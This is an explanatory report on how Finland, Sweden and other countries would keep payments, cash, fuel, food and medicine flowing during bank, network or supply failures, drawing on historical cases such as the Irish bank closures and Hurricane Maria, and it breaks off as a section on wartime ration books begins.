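Finland has gone furthest with payments. In 2022 the authorities set up a national backup for everyday payments in case a bank or the normal European systems failed. In *Financial sector contingency planning will help ensure continued functioning of society*, Tissari and Wathén warned that banks' growing use of outside service providers was adding to the risk. They also cited a 2022 government report that found financial firms' preparedness did not fully meet official aims because the rules were too general.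 EU rules in force since January 2025 are more specific about testing and managing computer risks.

In a June 2024 item listed on its page *Together, we can accomplish great things and endure any hardships*, the agency reported that critical organisations, too, are becoming more dependent on cloud services. The agency can demand information from a Finnish company that rents a foreign cloud service, but after a worldwide failure the foreign provider would decide which customers to restore first, and Finland would be a small market.

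### Why did Finland keep its system?

The agency's origins go back to a national board for economic defence in the 1950s and to committees on the wartime economy in the 1920s. Finland passed new laws on emergency powers in 1991 and on security of supply in 1992, while Britain and Sweden were dismantling their systems.

Geography is part of the explanation. Finland stayed outside NATO until 2023 and sends most of its foreign trade across the Baltic, but Sweden was also outside NATO and relied on the same sea, so those factors can't be the whole reason. Finland's border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, and the memory of fighting the Soviet Union twice during the Second World War, probably made Finnish politicians less willing to assume that the danger had passed.

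Finland's way of funding the system probably also helped. A separate levy meant the agency didn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year, and companies bore much of the cost. These explanations are plausible, but their effects are hard to separate.

### Money and oversight

The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that annual revenue from the levy that funds the system had almost halved since the early 2000s, after inflation, and no longer covered even the cost of stockpiling. In 2027 the levy should raise more than double the €42.5 million a year given on the National Emergency Supply Agency's older *Funding and legislation* page. That may be enough to reverse the decline, but it may not cover the system's wider goals. The auditors found that the government had set these goals without saying what they would cost or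 which should come first if money ran short.

The fund had also paid some costs that were other authorities' responsibility, including salaries at the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministries had sometimes budgeted nothing for critical functions, so the agency paid for them. The new Act bars the agency from giving grants for work that is another authority's legal duty, but the fund can still pay for cybersecurity measures essential to security of supply.

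The agency's best-known failure came early in the pandemic, when it bought face masks that turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals. Its chief executive resigned. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the agency had been under heavy pressure, and nobody faced charges.

Five years later, the auditors found that the chief executive still had too much power. The chief executive set nearly all the agency's guidelines and was responsible for both its risk management and its control of the companies it owned. Changes to fuel transport contracts had increased the debts of shipping companies, yet the ministry did not receive regular reports on such risks. The new Act replaced the agency's board with a director general and a steering group with members from all the ministries. The ministries can now see the agency's finances more clearly, but the director general still decides most matters.

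### Could another country copy it?

The agency compared Finland's system with those of six other countries, including Sweden, Germany and the United States, and judged the cooperation between Finnish companies and the state exceptional in quality and scope. This is the agency's assessment of its own work, although the system has attracted interest abroad. Heli Tammivuori, who directs the agency's work with companies, said that each country prepares according to its own culture.

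Another government could create a levy and a fund by passing a law, but the pools would be harder to reproduce. Finland has only about 5.6 million people, and two retail groups sell most of its groceries, so a few managers can represent much of the food trade. A larger country would have to bring together many more firms and persuade them to trust the state with information about their weaknesses. In the United States, some infrastructure companies cut back contact with federal agencies after losing legal protection for what they shared. Finland's maritime and air transport pools, by contrast, have been working together for 20 years.

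## How would people pay if banks and card networks were down?

A card purchase normally involves four parties: the customer, the merchant, the bank that issued the card, and the acquirer, a company that handles the merchant's card sales. If the merchant can't reach the bank for approval, someone else has to decide whether to trust the customer, and someone has to take the loss if the customer doesn't have the money.

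### Paying by card without a connection

Since 1 July 2026, Swedes should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card even if data links fail for up to seven days. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, has a legal duty to make sure people can pay in crises and in war, and it negotiated the arrangement with banks, card networks and shops.

The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains how an offline card payment works. The customer inserts the physical card and enters the PIN. The chip then approves or refuses the purchase by itself, and the terminal saves the transaction. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the transaction to the acquirer, which pays the merchant. The customer's bank debits the account and pays the acquirer.

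A card's chip can't check the account balance offline, so it relies on limits set in advance. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), a memo recording the agreement, describes two. Shops can accept at least 2,000 kronor (about €200) per purchase at the bank's risk. The chip also limits the total a customer can spend offline, and on new cards this total should cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases.

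Suppose a card's chip has a total limit of 2,500 kronor. The cardholder could spend 1,400 kronor on groceries and 900 on fuel, but the chip would then decline a 300-krona purchase at the pharmacy. The count resets only when the card is next approved online, and the bank can't raise the limit while the connection is down.

If the account turns out to be empty, the bank still has to pay for any purchase within these limits and then recover the money from the customer, so it has in effect made a small loan. This would be useful in a long outage, which might also delay many people's wages. Because the bank may end up lending money, it gives offline cards only to people who qualify for an overdraft. The largest group who don't qualify is people under 18.

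Sweden's agreement on offline card payments covers seven card issuers, including Swedbank, Nordea and Handelsbanken, as well as Visa, Mastercard and four acquirers. Large grocery and pharmacy chains have joined, along with trade bodies for shops and fuel companies. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) reports that the vast majority of Visa and Mastercard cards these issuers had given to adults were covered at launch. Petrol stations can accept the cards offline only if they are staffed.

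All of this is voluntary, and the memo's only request is that each party "strive" to do its part. Banks also had to raise the limits on many older cards by updating the chip or replacing the card, and each bank agreed its own timetable with the Riksbank. Two customers' cards could therefore reach their limits at different points.

### What offline cards can't do

Offline card payments still need electricity, and they don't help if a shop's tills are down, as Coop's were in 2021. The terminal may also hold the only record of its offline sales until the connection returns, so an attacker who wiped it could leave the shop unable to collect the money.

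Offline payments also have to be checked against the bank's records later. If intruders had altered those records, shops could sell groceries all week, but the bank would have no reliable balances to deduct the payments from.

Many people have also stopped carrying cards. In Finland, up to 78% of payments at terminals are contactless, and a growing share of those are made by phone, according to *On card-based payments during prolonged disruptions* (2025), a report by Finance Finland, the trade body for the country's banks and insurers. A Swede who pays only by phone would have to find their card and remember a PIN they may not have used for months. Swish, the Swedish phone payment service, also needs a connection, though the Riksbank and the company behind Swish are studying an offline version.

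Finnish shops can accept phone payments through delayed authorisation. The terminal stores the approval request and sends it to the bank when the connection returns, after the customer has left with the goods. If the card is blocked or the account is empty, the bank refuses the payment and the shop loses the money. Shops can reduce this risk by capping the amount or restricting what people can buy.

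Finance Finland wants shops to accept both chip-and-PIN payments and payments with delayed authorisation, because a rule allowing only chip and PIN would exclude many customers. It reports that banks approve most delayed payments without trouble. Its point about customers is sound, but it represents the banks, and shops bear the loss when a delayed payment is refused. A small grocer in a poor district might reasonably decide to take only chip and PIN, or only cash.

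It also favors voluntary arrangements over laws, partly because a Finnish law can't bind a foreign card network. It describes Estonia's legislation as neither optimal nor free of problems. Norway and Denmark can do more on their own because they still have national card systems, while Finland and Sweden rely on international ones.

Finance Finland roughly estimates that card payments could continue for about a week without a connection, assuming the electricity and the shop's cash register are working. In a longer outage, it writes, somebody would have to consider how to support merchants and banks that were losing money. The report leaves open who would pay for that support.

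### When the bank itself has failed

Finland's 2022 payments backup relies on customers' account and debit card details, which banks must by law regularly report to the Financial Stability Authority, the agency that deals with failing banks. If a bank has a severe and prolonged breakdown, the authority can use those details to run basic accounts for its customers in the national emergency account system, according to the Bank of Finland's *Securing daily payments*.

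Finland's government decides when to activate the backup payment system. Customers would not have to apply or change banks. They could receive wages, make transfers within Finland, pay by debit card and withdraw cash from some machines, but they couldn't use credit cards. Moving the data might take a few days, and wages and benefits might arrive a few days late, according to *Securing daily payments*, guidance from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health. The system cost €6.6 million to set up, just over €1 per resident.

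The two Finnish fallbacks operate independently but could work one after the other. If a bank failed on a Monday, many of its customers could use their cards offline until the emergency accounts opened later that week. But some debit cards don't work offline, and their owners would need cash, an account at another bank or a shop willing to take the risk.

The emergency accounts can only be as accurate as the banks' reports. Any payment made after the last report would presumably be missing until somebody added it. If intruders had changed balances before the report, the emergency system would start with false figures. But the regular reports do provide account data outside the bank, which many countries cannot count on having.

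The Finnish authorities describe the system mainly as a way to help the customers of one failed bank while the others operate normally, so it is harder to judge what would happen if several large banks failed in the same week. The Bank of Finland is responsible for keeping domestic payments between banks moving if the usual European systems fail.

### How far would Sweden's cash go?

Cash works without a chip, an account or a data link. In March 2026 the Riksbank advised households to keep 1,000 kronor at home for each adult, enough for a week's essential purchases, preferably in several denominations. The Riksbank's *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026) also suggests having cards from two networks and using cash from time to time so that the businesses that handle it can keep operating.

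If all of Sweden's roughly 8.4 million adults followed the advice, they would hold about 8.4 billion kronor in cash. According to the Riksbank's annual report, 56 billion kronor in notes and coins was in circulation at the end of 2025. Households would need about 15% of that total, so they could build up the advised amount without exhausting the supply.

The Riksbank chose 1,000 kronor to cover a week's essentials, which implies that the whole country needs 8.4 billion kronor for a week. As a rough check, researchers in Finland put a minimum monthly budget for a single woman under 45 at €256 for food, €30 for health and €96 for transport in the Helsinki region. That is about €88 a week, close to the value of 1,000 kronor, which RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, put at around €93. Neither figure allows for children, and a single parent with two children would probably run out well before the week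 ended.

All the cash in Sweden would cover nearly seven weeks of essentials even if nobody spent the same note twice. But nobody would share it out evenly, and after the first week most of the 8.4 billion kronor held by households would be in shop tills. It would return to households only if shops paid it out as wages or handed it to customers, or if banks collected it and restocked cash machines with it.

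Many people would also start with less cash than the Riksbank advises. About eight in ten Swedes have some at home, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026), though some may have only a single note. If the other two in ten each tried to withdraw 1,000 kronor on the first day, about 1.7 million people would need a working cash machine.

Cash machines can fail even when computers, roads and electricity are all working, as happened in Sweden in 2025. Bankomat, a company owned by the banks, used to rely on the transport firm Loomis to fill its machines, but took over the work itself in mid-2025. As a result, up to 30% of its machines were out of service at times between May and September, according to the Riksbank, and some counties had only one or a few working.

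The banks still officially met their legal target, which is for 99.7% of the population to have a place to withdraw cash within 25 kilometres of home. This was partly because the count includes ICA supermarkets, which made up about 41% of the withdrawal points in December 2025. Only customers of ICA Banken and Swedbank can withdraw money there, and only if staff think there is enough in the till. The rules also take little account of how many people a withdrawal point could serve in a crisis. The banks could remove 838 machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still comply.

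The Riksbank has opened new cash offices in Malmö and Sundsvall to make notes available in more parts of the country. At the time of its report, only Bankomat and Loomis had agreements to collect notes from the Riksbank's offices. If an attack stopped both companies from planning their deliveries, the notes could stay in the vaults.

People also need somewhere to spend their cash. Swedish shops could long refuse it, but since 1 July 2026 a law has required food shops and pharmacies with staffed checkouts to accept it, with some exceptions. The Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* summarises the new rules. The Riksbank also wanted the law to cover staffed petrol stations. All the large chains with staffed stations already take cash, so the requirement would have been a small burden on them and would have stopped them from dropping cash later.

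### Flying banknotes to Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut off electricity across the island. Its 3.4 million residents could no longer pay by card or online. Businesses began paying their staff in cash, and banks' cash orders rose to as much as 700% above their normal daily level, according to American Banker's *Fed's emergency cash plan swings into action in Puerto Rico*.

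The Federal Reserve had prepared for such a surge in demand for cash. It had about $350 million stored in Puerto Rico before the storm, the territory's financial commissioner told VACB Community Banker (2018), a banking trade magazine. The New York Fed, which normally supplies the territory, also had an agreement with the Atlanta Fed's Miami branch that each would step in for the other, and their staff practised this every year.

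They needed the agreement almost at once. Because the airports were damaged, planes could land only in daylight, which ruled out flights from New York. The Atlanta Fed (2018) reported that Miami took over on 26 September with a plane chartered from Orlando, which a co-founder of Southwest Airlines helped to arrange through his industry contacts. Such operations usually last a couple of days, but this one lasted two weeks and carried $670 million. In September and October the Federal Reserve supplied Puerto Rico's banks with more than $1 billion, seven times the amount a year earlier and almost $300 per resident.

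As in 1999, the country had enough banknotes, but some areas ran short because armoured vans could not get through blocked roads and many bank branches had no power. Banco Popular, a large local bank, expected to open 60 of its about 170 branches for four hours on one Monday in early October. The Federal Reserve was responsible for getting cash to two vaults on the island, and local banks had to get it from there to their customers.

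Harvey and Montgomery use Hurricane Maria to argue for planning the recovery of the whole economy. The episode supports their argument fairly well. Officials had planned and rehearsed the cash delivery, and it succeeded, but getting the cash from the vault to customers depended on fuel, roads and electricity that the Federal Reserve did not control.

After a cyberattack on the banks' own systems, the roads might be clear and the branches fully staffed and stocked with banknotes, but clerks would not know how much to give each person. In Puerto Rico, the accounts were intact, and a branch with power and a connection could look up a customer's balance. A modern branch without those records would need something like the American rules of 1961, such as a fixed weekly sum for each customer and a paper list of who had already received it.

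### Ireland's uncleared cheques

An industrial dispute closed Ireland's main banks, the Associated Banks, from 1 May to 17 November 1970. They had 640 branches and held about 60% of the country's deposits. People managed by continuing to write cheques, even though nobody could clear them. By the end of the dispute, about ten million cheques worth more than £3,000 million had changed hands, according to *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016).

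During the bank closure, shops and pubs did much of the banks' work. Shops collected more cash than they needed, so they gave banknotes to factories that were short of cash for wages and took cheques in return. Workers then spent their wages in the shops. A publican near Dublin said he was holding cheques for thousands of pounds but was not worried, because he took them only from regulars. Staff at Dunnes, a large chain store, often had to decide whether to cash cheques for strangers.

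Some cheques circulated almost like banknotes. The Irish central bank believed that this was rare and that most people kept the cheques they received. But Krueger (2018) points out in *Money and Credit* that a few cheques could have accounted for a large share of payments. If one cheque in ten was used for nine payments and the rest for one each, that tenth of the cheques would have accounted for half of all payments.

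Krueger also lists advantages that had little to do with Irish ingenuity. Smaller banks and the Post Office Savings Bank stayed open, and deposits at the smaller banks rose by 70%. People saw the closure coming and withdrew cash. British pounds were worth the same as Irish ones, and the amount circulating in Ireland rose from £5 million to about £40 million. The government kept paying wages and pensions in cash. Most importantly, nobody doubted that the banks were solvent and would honour good cheques when they reopened.

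Norman and Zimmerman report, however, that 60% of firms had to move staff onto improvised financial work. One builder spent Wednesday to Friday of each week looking for cash to pay his ten workers, and said he would otherwise have employed 30. People who lived on income from British government bonds went unpaid because the register of owners was locked in a bank vault.

Historians disagree about how well the wider economy coped, and even about the findings of the standard study, by the economist Antoin Murphy (1978). According to Norman and Zimmerman, Murphy found no evidence that the 1970 closure hurt retail sales. Krueger reports that Murphy found significant falls in two of seven months. In *Banks and the Economy* (2026), Horgan, Kenny and Lennard also read Murphy as showing that sales fell significantly during the strikes.

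Research on an earlier three-month closure, in 1966, weakens the popular story that bank closures barely affected Ireland. Official and independent forecasters had expected the economy to grow by 3.5% to 3.8% that year, but it grew by 0.8%. Other strikes may explain part of the shortfall, including one by British seamen that began in the same month as the closure. Still, output fell in the quarter when the banks closed and recovered in the next, so the closure probably did hurt the economy.

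Horgan and colleagues found that the first two months were generally the worst, perhaps because people learned to cope after that. But Krueger argues that the arrangements of 1970 were becoming more dangerous. Both could be right, because unpaid cheques keep piling up even as people get better at using cheques.

Krueger sets out a condition for a trader to get through the reopening of the banks safely:

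(1 − f)R + D + C + O ≥ W

R is the value of the cheques the trader has received, and f is the share of them that will bounce. D is the money in the trader's bank account when the closure began, C is cash in hand, O is the overdraft the bank will allow, and W is the value of the cheques the trader has written. Suppose a shopkeeper has £1,000 in the bank, no spare cash and no overdraft, and each month receives and writes cheques worth £2,000. If 5% of the cheques received will bounce, the shopkeeper loses £100 a month without knowing it. The £1,000 would cover these losses for ten months, or for five months if 10% will bounce.

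The shopkeeper's own cheques become riskier too, because the people who accept them now depend on customers they have never met. Irish retailers seem to have recognised this risk. In a much longer closure, about 60% of those surveyed would have accepted cheques only for a limited time or were unsure how far they would have continued. Some cheques from 1970 bounced, and people remembered this when the banks closed again in 1976. One publican put up a banner refusing to cash cheques.

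A country that tried this today would lack some of the advantages Ireland had in 1970. Most Swedes and Finns have no cheque book, a supermarket cashier knows far fewer customers than a village publican did, and employers rarely hold cash for wages. A cyberattack might also come without warning. It could make people doubt that the banks' records would be right when they reopened, whereas people in 1970 believed the accounts behind their cheques were safe.

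Delayed card authorisation is probably the closest modern equivalent, since the shop hands over goods before learning whether the bank will pay. But it needs a working terminal. Without one, a shop could write down a customer's name and account number and ask for a signature, though most shops would be unwilling to keep doing this for strangers.

A government could make signed paper slips safer for shops to accept by guaranteeing payment up to a fixed weekly sum per person, much as Swedish banks now guarantee offline card purchases. Neither Sweden nor Finland appears to have published such a scheme. Officials would need a way to stop one person from signing for groceries in ten shops on the same day, because paper slips can't track a person's total spending across shops as a card's chip does.

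## How long would stocks of food, fuel and medicine last, and could they be moved without computers?

Finland's emergency stores hold enough grain for nine months of average consumption, up from six before a round of buying that began in December 2022, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed*. If normal deliveries stopped, people who could still pay would depend on stocks like this one. The grain would last longer if Finnish farms kept bringing in harvests, and would run out sooner if people ate more bread because other food was missing. It would have to reach a mill, a bakery and a shop before anyone could eat it.

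### What a day of stock means

At the end of 2021 the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the federal government's store of crude oil, held 594.7 million barrels. The Department of Energy's *SPR Quick Facts* equates this to about 1,206 days of net imports (imports minus exports), a measure that would matter if foreign tankers stopped arriving. A failure inside the country could stop American wells and pipelines too, so total consumption is a better guide in that case. Americans use roughly 20 million barrels of oil products a day, which the reserve would have covered for only about 30 days.

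Most official targets for oil stocks are measured in days of net imports. The International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of 32 countries set up in 1974 to respond together to oil shortages, requires members that are net importers to hold reserves equal to 90 days of the previous year's net imports. Companies' stocks count towards the total. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) explains that the United States has no 90-day obligation because it is now a net exporter.

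EU countries must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is higher (Lagrange, *EU preparedness 2025-2026*, 2025). A country that uses 100,000 barrels a day and imports 80,000 of them would have to hold 7.2 million barrels, enough for 72 days of normal use. If it imported only 50,000 a day, 90 days of imports would cover just 45 days of use, so the 61-day rule would apply instead. Eurostat's *Emergency oil stocks slightly down; commercial stocks up in July 2026* (2026) shows that about 42% of the EU's emergency stocks were crude oil, which must be refined before vehicles can use it.

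Sweden plans its food stocks around a diet of 3,000 calories per person per day, to be provided by stored grain and wartime farming together, according to Callisen's *Etablering av beredskapslager för spannmål*. The Board of Agriculture is therefore storing farm supplies as well as grain. Its report *En robust livsmedelsförsörjning i krig och kris* lists seed, fertiliser, pesticides and protein feed. The reasoning is the same as Winter's at RAND in 1963, that a stock only has to last until production catches up.

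### Who owns the goods, and who keeps them fresh

The American government owns and fully funds its oil reserve. The oil sits in 60 salt caverns at four sites in Texas and Louisiana, close to many refineries but far from most drivers. Crude keeps for decades, but it warms up underground and can give off flammable gas, so staff may have to cool or treat it before delivery. The pumps, pipes and wells also wear out, and GAO reports a maintenance backlog of about $230 million. The Department of Energy estimated that buying the oil to refill the reserve would cost about $20 billion, but Congress provided $171 million. Meanwhile, the government kept releasing oil because of the war in Iran, and by 27 November 2026 the reserve was almost exactly at its record low of August 1982 (Jeles, *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures*, 2026; Raw Story, *Trump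 drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix*, 2026).

Switzerland relies on compulsory stocks, which companies must by law hold for a national emergency. According to *Strategic stockpiling*, by the Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES), the companies sell the oldest goods through their normal trade and replace them, and FONES or a control centre checks the amounts. This rotation keeps food and medicine fresh, and the goods are stored in warehouses that already supply shops. Customers presumably pay for the stocks through slightly higher prices. But the emergency goods depend on the same warehouse software as everything else the company sells.

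Companies can also store less than the rules require. In April 2026 Switzerland's compulsory stock of aviation fuel was too small, according to Bluewin's *Switzerland has less petroleum in storage than it should have* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss aviation fuel reserves below mandatory levels* put it at 72 days instead of the required 90.

Under a third arrangement, the state owns the goods and a company rotates them. Sweden's Board of Agriculture prefers this for farm supplies because the state could use them immediately in a sudden crisis. For grain in the four northernmost counties, the board's *Mat i hela landet oavsett vad som händer* recommends combining this arrangement with stores that the state both owns and rotates. Those counties depend entirely on food transported from the south. A purely commercial system would probably leave most of the grain in the south, where the mills and customers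 are.

Finland mixes these methods. The state and the oil industry share the duty to store fuel, according to the IEA's *Finland's legislation on oil security*. Medicine companies, pharmacies and hospitals hold reserves by law, according to *National Emergency Supply Agency*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

The Swiss levels below come from FONES's *Range of compulsory stocks* and, for medicines, from an older list by FONES.

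| Stock | Amount or duration | Date | What the duration assumes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: grain | 9 months | After purchases begun in December 2022 | Average consumption | National Emergency Supply Agency |
| Finland: fuel | 5 months | Undated | Normal consumption | *National Emergency Supply Agency* |
| Finland: medicines | 12 months | Undated | Basis not stated | *National Emergency Supply Agency* |
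| Sweden: grain and farm supplies | No published duration; stores due 2026–2028 | 2026 | 3,000 calories a day, with wartime farming | Callisen |
| Sweden: medicines | State stores being rebuilt; apparently no published duration | 2026 | None | None |
| Switzerland: food | 2 to 4 months | Undated | Average demand | FONES |
| Switzerland: petrol, diesel, heating oil | 4.5 months | Undated | Average demand | FONES |
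| Switzerland: aviation fuel | 72 days; target 90 | April 2026 | Average sales over three years | Swissinfo |
| Switzerland: medicines | Anti-infectives 5–6 months, vaccines 4, strong painkillers 3 | Undated, older list | Demand for each type | FONES |
| EU: emergency oil | 103.5 million tonnes | July 2026 | Legal minimum of 90 days' net imports or 61 days' use | Eurostat |
| US: Strategic Petroleum Reserve | 270.5 million barrels, about 13.5 days | 27 November 2026 | All US oil use, with no imports or production | Jeles |
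| US: Strategic National Stockpile | No published duration | 2026 | Health emergencies, not everyday use | None |

The Finnish fuel and medicine figures are the least reliable. They come from an article whose six-month figure for grain is out of date, so they may be too. A single figure for medicines also can't be right for every drug. The Finnish Government has proposed updating the list of drug types that companies must store and letting them hold less of a product whose sales have fallen sharply.

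The U.S. Strategic National Stockpile holds supplies such as vaccines, antidotes and ventilators for pandemics and attacks, and the government keeps most of the inventory secret. The stockpile would do little for a patient whose pharmacy has lost its supplier of a common blood pressure pill.

Swiss food stocks cover two to four months. They might last longer, because the country produces about half of its own food, according to SwissCommunity's *Switzerland's emergency stocks*. If Swiss farms kept supplying half of every product, a three-month stock would last six months. But farms produce little in winter, and they need fuel. The stocks covered 12 months during the Cold War, before the government cut them in the 1990s.

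Sweden is starting from much less. In February 2026 the government drafted a law on emergency stocks in the food chain, *Beredskapslager i livsmedelskedjan* (Regeringen, 2026). It covers necessary food and food that matters greatly to people's will to defend the country. The 2026 budget included 575 million kronor for grain stores, or about 54 kronor per resident, according to CBS News' *Sweden to set up emergency grain reserves in country's north*.

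### The European stockpiling strategy

In July 2025 the European Commission published the EU's first stockpiling strategy. It proposed larger reserves at EU level, common lists of essential supplies for different crises, and a network in which governments would compare their stocks. It also called for better ways to transport the goods. The strategy left most stocks under national control and did not require every country's stocks to last a set number of days.

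The most visible results so far concern medicine and oil. In November 2026 the Commission published five plans for health emergencies such as pandemic influenza and Ebola, according to The Brussels Times' *Health emergency blueprints spotlight various EU vulnerabilities* (2026). The plans list the tests, vaccines and treatments Europe might need, the gaps in what it has, and possible steps from research to stockpiling. They could help governments decide what to buy, but they concentrate on rare threats, while a wholesaler's computer failure would mostly affect everyday medicines.

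The oil changes came from a separate review that the Commission announced after the Middle East crisis. In a July note, the Commission wrote that the conflict had exposed "concrete operational failures" in the existing system, according to S&P Global's *EU oil stocks reform unlikely to revise 90-day storage target* (2026). Sources close to the talks expected the 90-day rule to stay and the mix of fuels to change. Europa Press' *Bruselas propone reforzar las reservas de diésel y queroseno* (2026) reported that on 2 December the Commission proposed larger diesel and kerosene reserves and more refining in a crisis. More diesel would be especially useful in a digital failure because, unlike crude, it can fuel lorries without first passing through a computer-controlled refinery. But the proposal is not yet law, and EU emergency oil stocks fell by 4.2% in the year to July 2026.

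### Why the release rate can matter more than the volume

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve was designed to release 4.4 million barrels of oil a day for up to 90 days, starting within 13 days of an order. That rate would cover 22% of the roughly 20 million barrels Americans use each day.

The oil in the reserve in late November 2026 would cover 13.5 days of American consumption if all of it could reach users as fast as they needed it. Under the original design, crews could remove up to 90% of the oil at each site, or about 243 million barrels. At the stated maximum rate, this would take:

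243 million barrels ÷ 4.4 million barrels a day ≈ 55 days

If every other source of oil stopped, the country might have to wait nearly two weeks for the first deliveries, and would then get about a fifth of its normal supply for 55 days. Twice as much oil would last 110 days, but users would still get only a fifth of what they needed each day.

No plausible failure would stop every other source while leaving the reserve untouched. The United States produced about 13.5 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, according to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026), and some of that production would probably continue. But the calculation overstates how fast the reserve could deliver oil, because its equipment could not reach 4.4 million barrels a day. In December 2025 the Department of Energy put the effective rate at 2.7 million, because one site was closed for construction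 and low oil levels slowed two others.

Pipelines reduce the rate further. At Bryan Mound in Texas, crews could pump out 1.5 million barrels a day, but the local pipelines and refineries could take only about 1 million. If each site is limited to the lower of its pumping and distribution rates, the total is about 2.2 million barrels a day, or 11% of American consumption. In a real shortage, the pipelines might have more room because they would be carrying less of their usual oil. The closed site may also have reopened since then. But the reserve has lost about a third of its oil since December 2025.

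Recent releases have been much slower than the stated maximum of 4.4 million barrels a day. In 2022 the reserve supplied about 1 million barrels a day for six months, and staff had to make repeated emergency repairs. In 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, expected a release of 172 million barrels to take about 120 days, according to Morningstar's *Here's the real story behind the record drop in America's oil reserves*. At the maximum rate it would have taken 39 days. These releases don't prove that the reserve couldn't go faster, since officials may have had no reason to try, but it has never had to sustain its stated maximum.

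The law also restricts some limited releases once the reserve falls to 252.4 million barrels, according to Quartz (2026). That was only about 18 million barrels below the November level. The president can still order a full release in a severe emergency.

### Getting the goods out without computers

In this table, "tested" means people have used the method in a real failure or in routine work. A tested method may still not work across a whole country.

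| Step | Method without the normal software | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oil reserve pumps | Crews work pumps and valves at the site | No published full-scale test |
| Pipelines | Staff control the line locally | Tested on one US line, for a short time |
| Fuel terminal loading | Staff prepare documents by hand | Tested; slow in some ports, failed where loading was automatic |
| Tanker scheduling | Fixed rounds, telephone and paper | No published large test |
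| Filling station pumps | Generator and handwritten sales | Partly tested; no method if the pump's own electronics fail |
| Food warehouses | Printed pallet list | Partly tested; no quick method if the only list is lost |
| Milling | Mobile mills | Proposed in Sweden; no published test |
| Refrigeration | Generator, thermometer and written log | Tested for short power cuts |
| Shop ordering | Standard deliveries and manual orders | Tested for about two weeks |
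| Prescriptions | Paper | Tested for new ones; none for repeats stored only in a database |
| Medicine batch records | Staff copy codes from the packs | Allowed in the EU; no published national test |
| Medicine cold storage | Thermometer, written log and backup power | Tested in routine work |

Crews release oil from an American cavern by pumping water into the bottom, which pushes the oil up through a well and into a pipeline. They need electricity, working valves and a fire suppression system. At one site, GAO found that a contractor had installed valve controls too high for staff to reach without a ladder. This fault would matter much more if the automatic controls failed and crews had to open the valves by hand. The reserve's emergency plans include operating equipment remotely and moving to another control centre. These plans make sense for a hurricane, but remote operation would not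 help if an intruder had taken over the control network.

In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down its main lines after a ransomware attack. It ran one line manually for a limited time, using fuel already in storage. This showed that staff could operate part of a pipeline by hand, but not that they could run the whole network for weeks.

Some fuel terminals kept loading in 2022 by using handwritten documents. But a written delivery order is useful only if somebody at the terminal can open the valve and measure the fuel by hand, so managers should find out how much of the loading is automatic.

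Tanker dispatchers also need to know which customers are running low. Many filling stations send their tank levels automatically. If those reports stopped, staff could measure the fuel with a dipstick and report the level by telephone or messenger. Dispatchers could then send tankers on fixed rounds, supplying hospitals and food depots before ordinary stations under whatever rationing rules the government had set.

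Emergency grain is easier to track than supermarket food. The four northern Swedish counties have roughly 900,000 residents. If flour provided half of the 3,000 calories a day, each person would need about 440 grams daily and the region about 400 tonnes, or about 13 lorries carrying 30 tonnes each. A few clerks with a map could plan those journeys, but not the deliveries of a supermarket chain that sends thousands of different products to hundreds of shops.

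The harder step would be turning the grain into flour. The Board of Agriculture wants mobile mills in northern Sweden because there would otherwise be nowhere nearby to mill the stored grain. A mobile mill that had enough fuel and could run without a network would also be a sensible fallback if a cyberattack stopped a large automated one. Finland's supply agency already makes emergency plans with grain mills and supermarket chains and keeps fuel for farm machinery and food transport, according to *Finland is ready for the next crisis*, an article by an agency official, copied on News Sniffer. Those plans cover more of the food supply chain than a grain reserve alone.

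Refrigeration depends more on electricity than on data. A cold store can often keep running when its office computers fail, as long as staff check the temperature and write it down. But in a long power cut, emergency power might run out within two days, as in the German scenario. Someone would then have to choose which frozen food to send out first, perhaps without the software that locates it.

Shops could start with a standard delivery each morning, such as bread, milk and tinned food, and correct the amounts by telephone. This would waste some food and leave gaps on the shelves, but shops would not have to count every product. Customers would also have to reach the shops. In Finland's planned crisis network, shops would be no more than 50 kilometres from consumers in urban areas and 150 in rural ones, according to Azernews. A customer at the rural limit would face a round trip of 300 kilometres,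 so households without fuel would need deliveries or food at home.

Medicines are the hardest stocks to release safely, because each patient has to get the right one. A doctor can write a new prescription on paper, and pharmacists know how to handle one. But many repeat prescriptions exist only in a database. If it failed, patients would have to bring other proof of their prescription, such as an old label, or see a doctor again. Thousands of people might need new prescriptions in the same week. An up-to-date printed list of each patient's medicines would help.

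Pharmacists in the EU normally scan a unique code on most prescription packs to check that the medicine is genuine. If the system fails, they may record the code and check it later. One pharmacy could manage this by hand for a while, but a wholesaler handling thousands of packs would have more trouble. The wholesaler would also need its batch records if a manufacturer recalled a faulty product. Without them, it might have to hold back every pack of that medicine, including the safe ones.

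Vaccines and insulin must be kept cold in transit as well as in the warehouse. Staff can use an insulated box, a thermometer and a written log, as many clinics already do. But if the temperature record is lost and nobody knows how long a delivery was warm, the pharmacist may have to throw it away, even in a shortage.

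## How would scarce food and fuel be shared out on paper?

When emergency stocks reach a shop or filling station, the first customers could take everything. The usual way to prevent this is rationing, which limits how much of a scarce good each person or household may get. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States rationed food and petrol for years using printed ration books and local clerks.

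### How a ration book worked

The British government began planning for rationing in 1936 and had printed ration books by 1938, according to the British Geriatrics Society's *As We Once Were*. Shoppers did not need them until January 1940.

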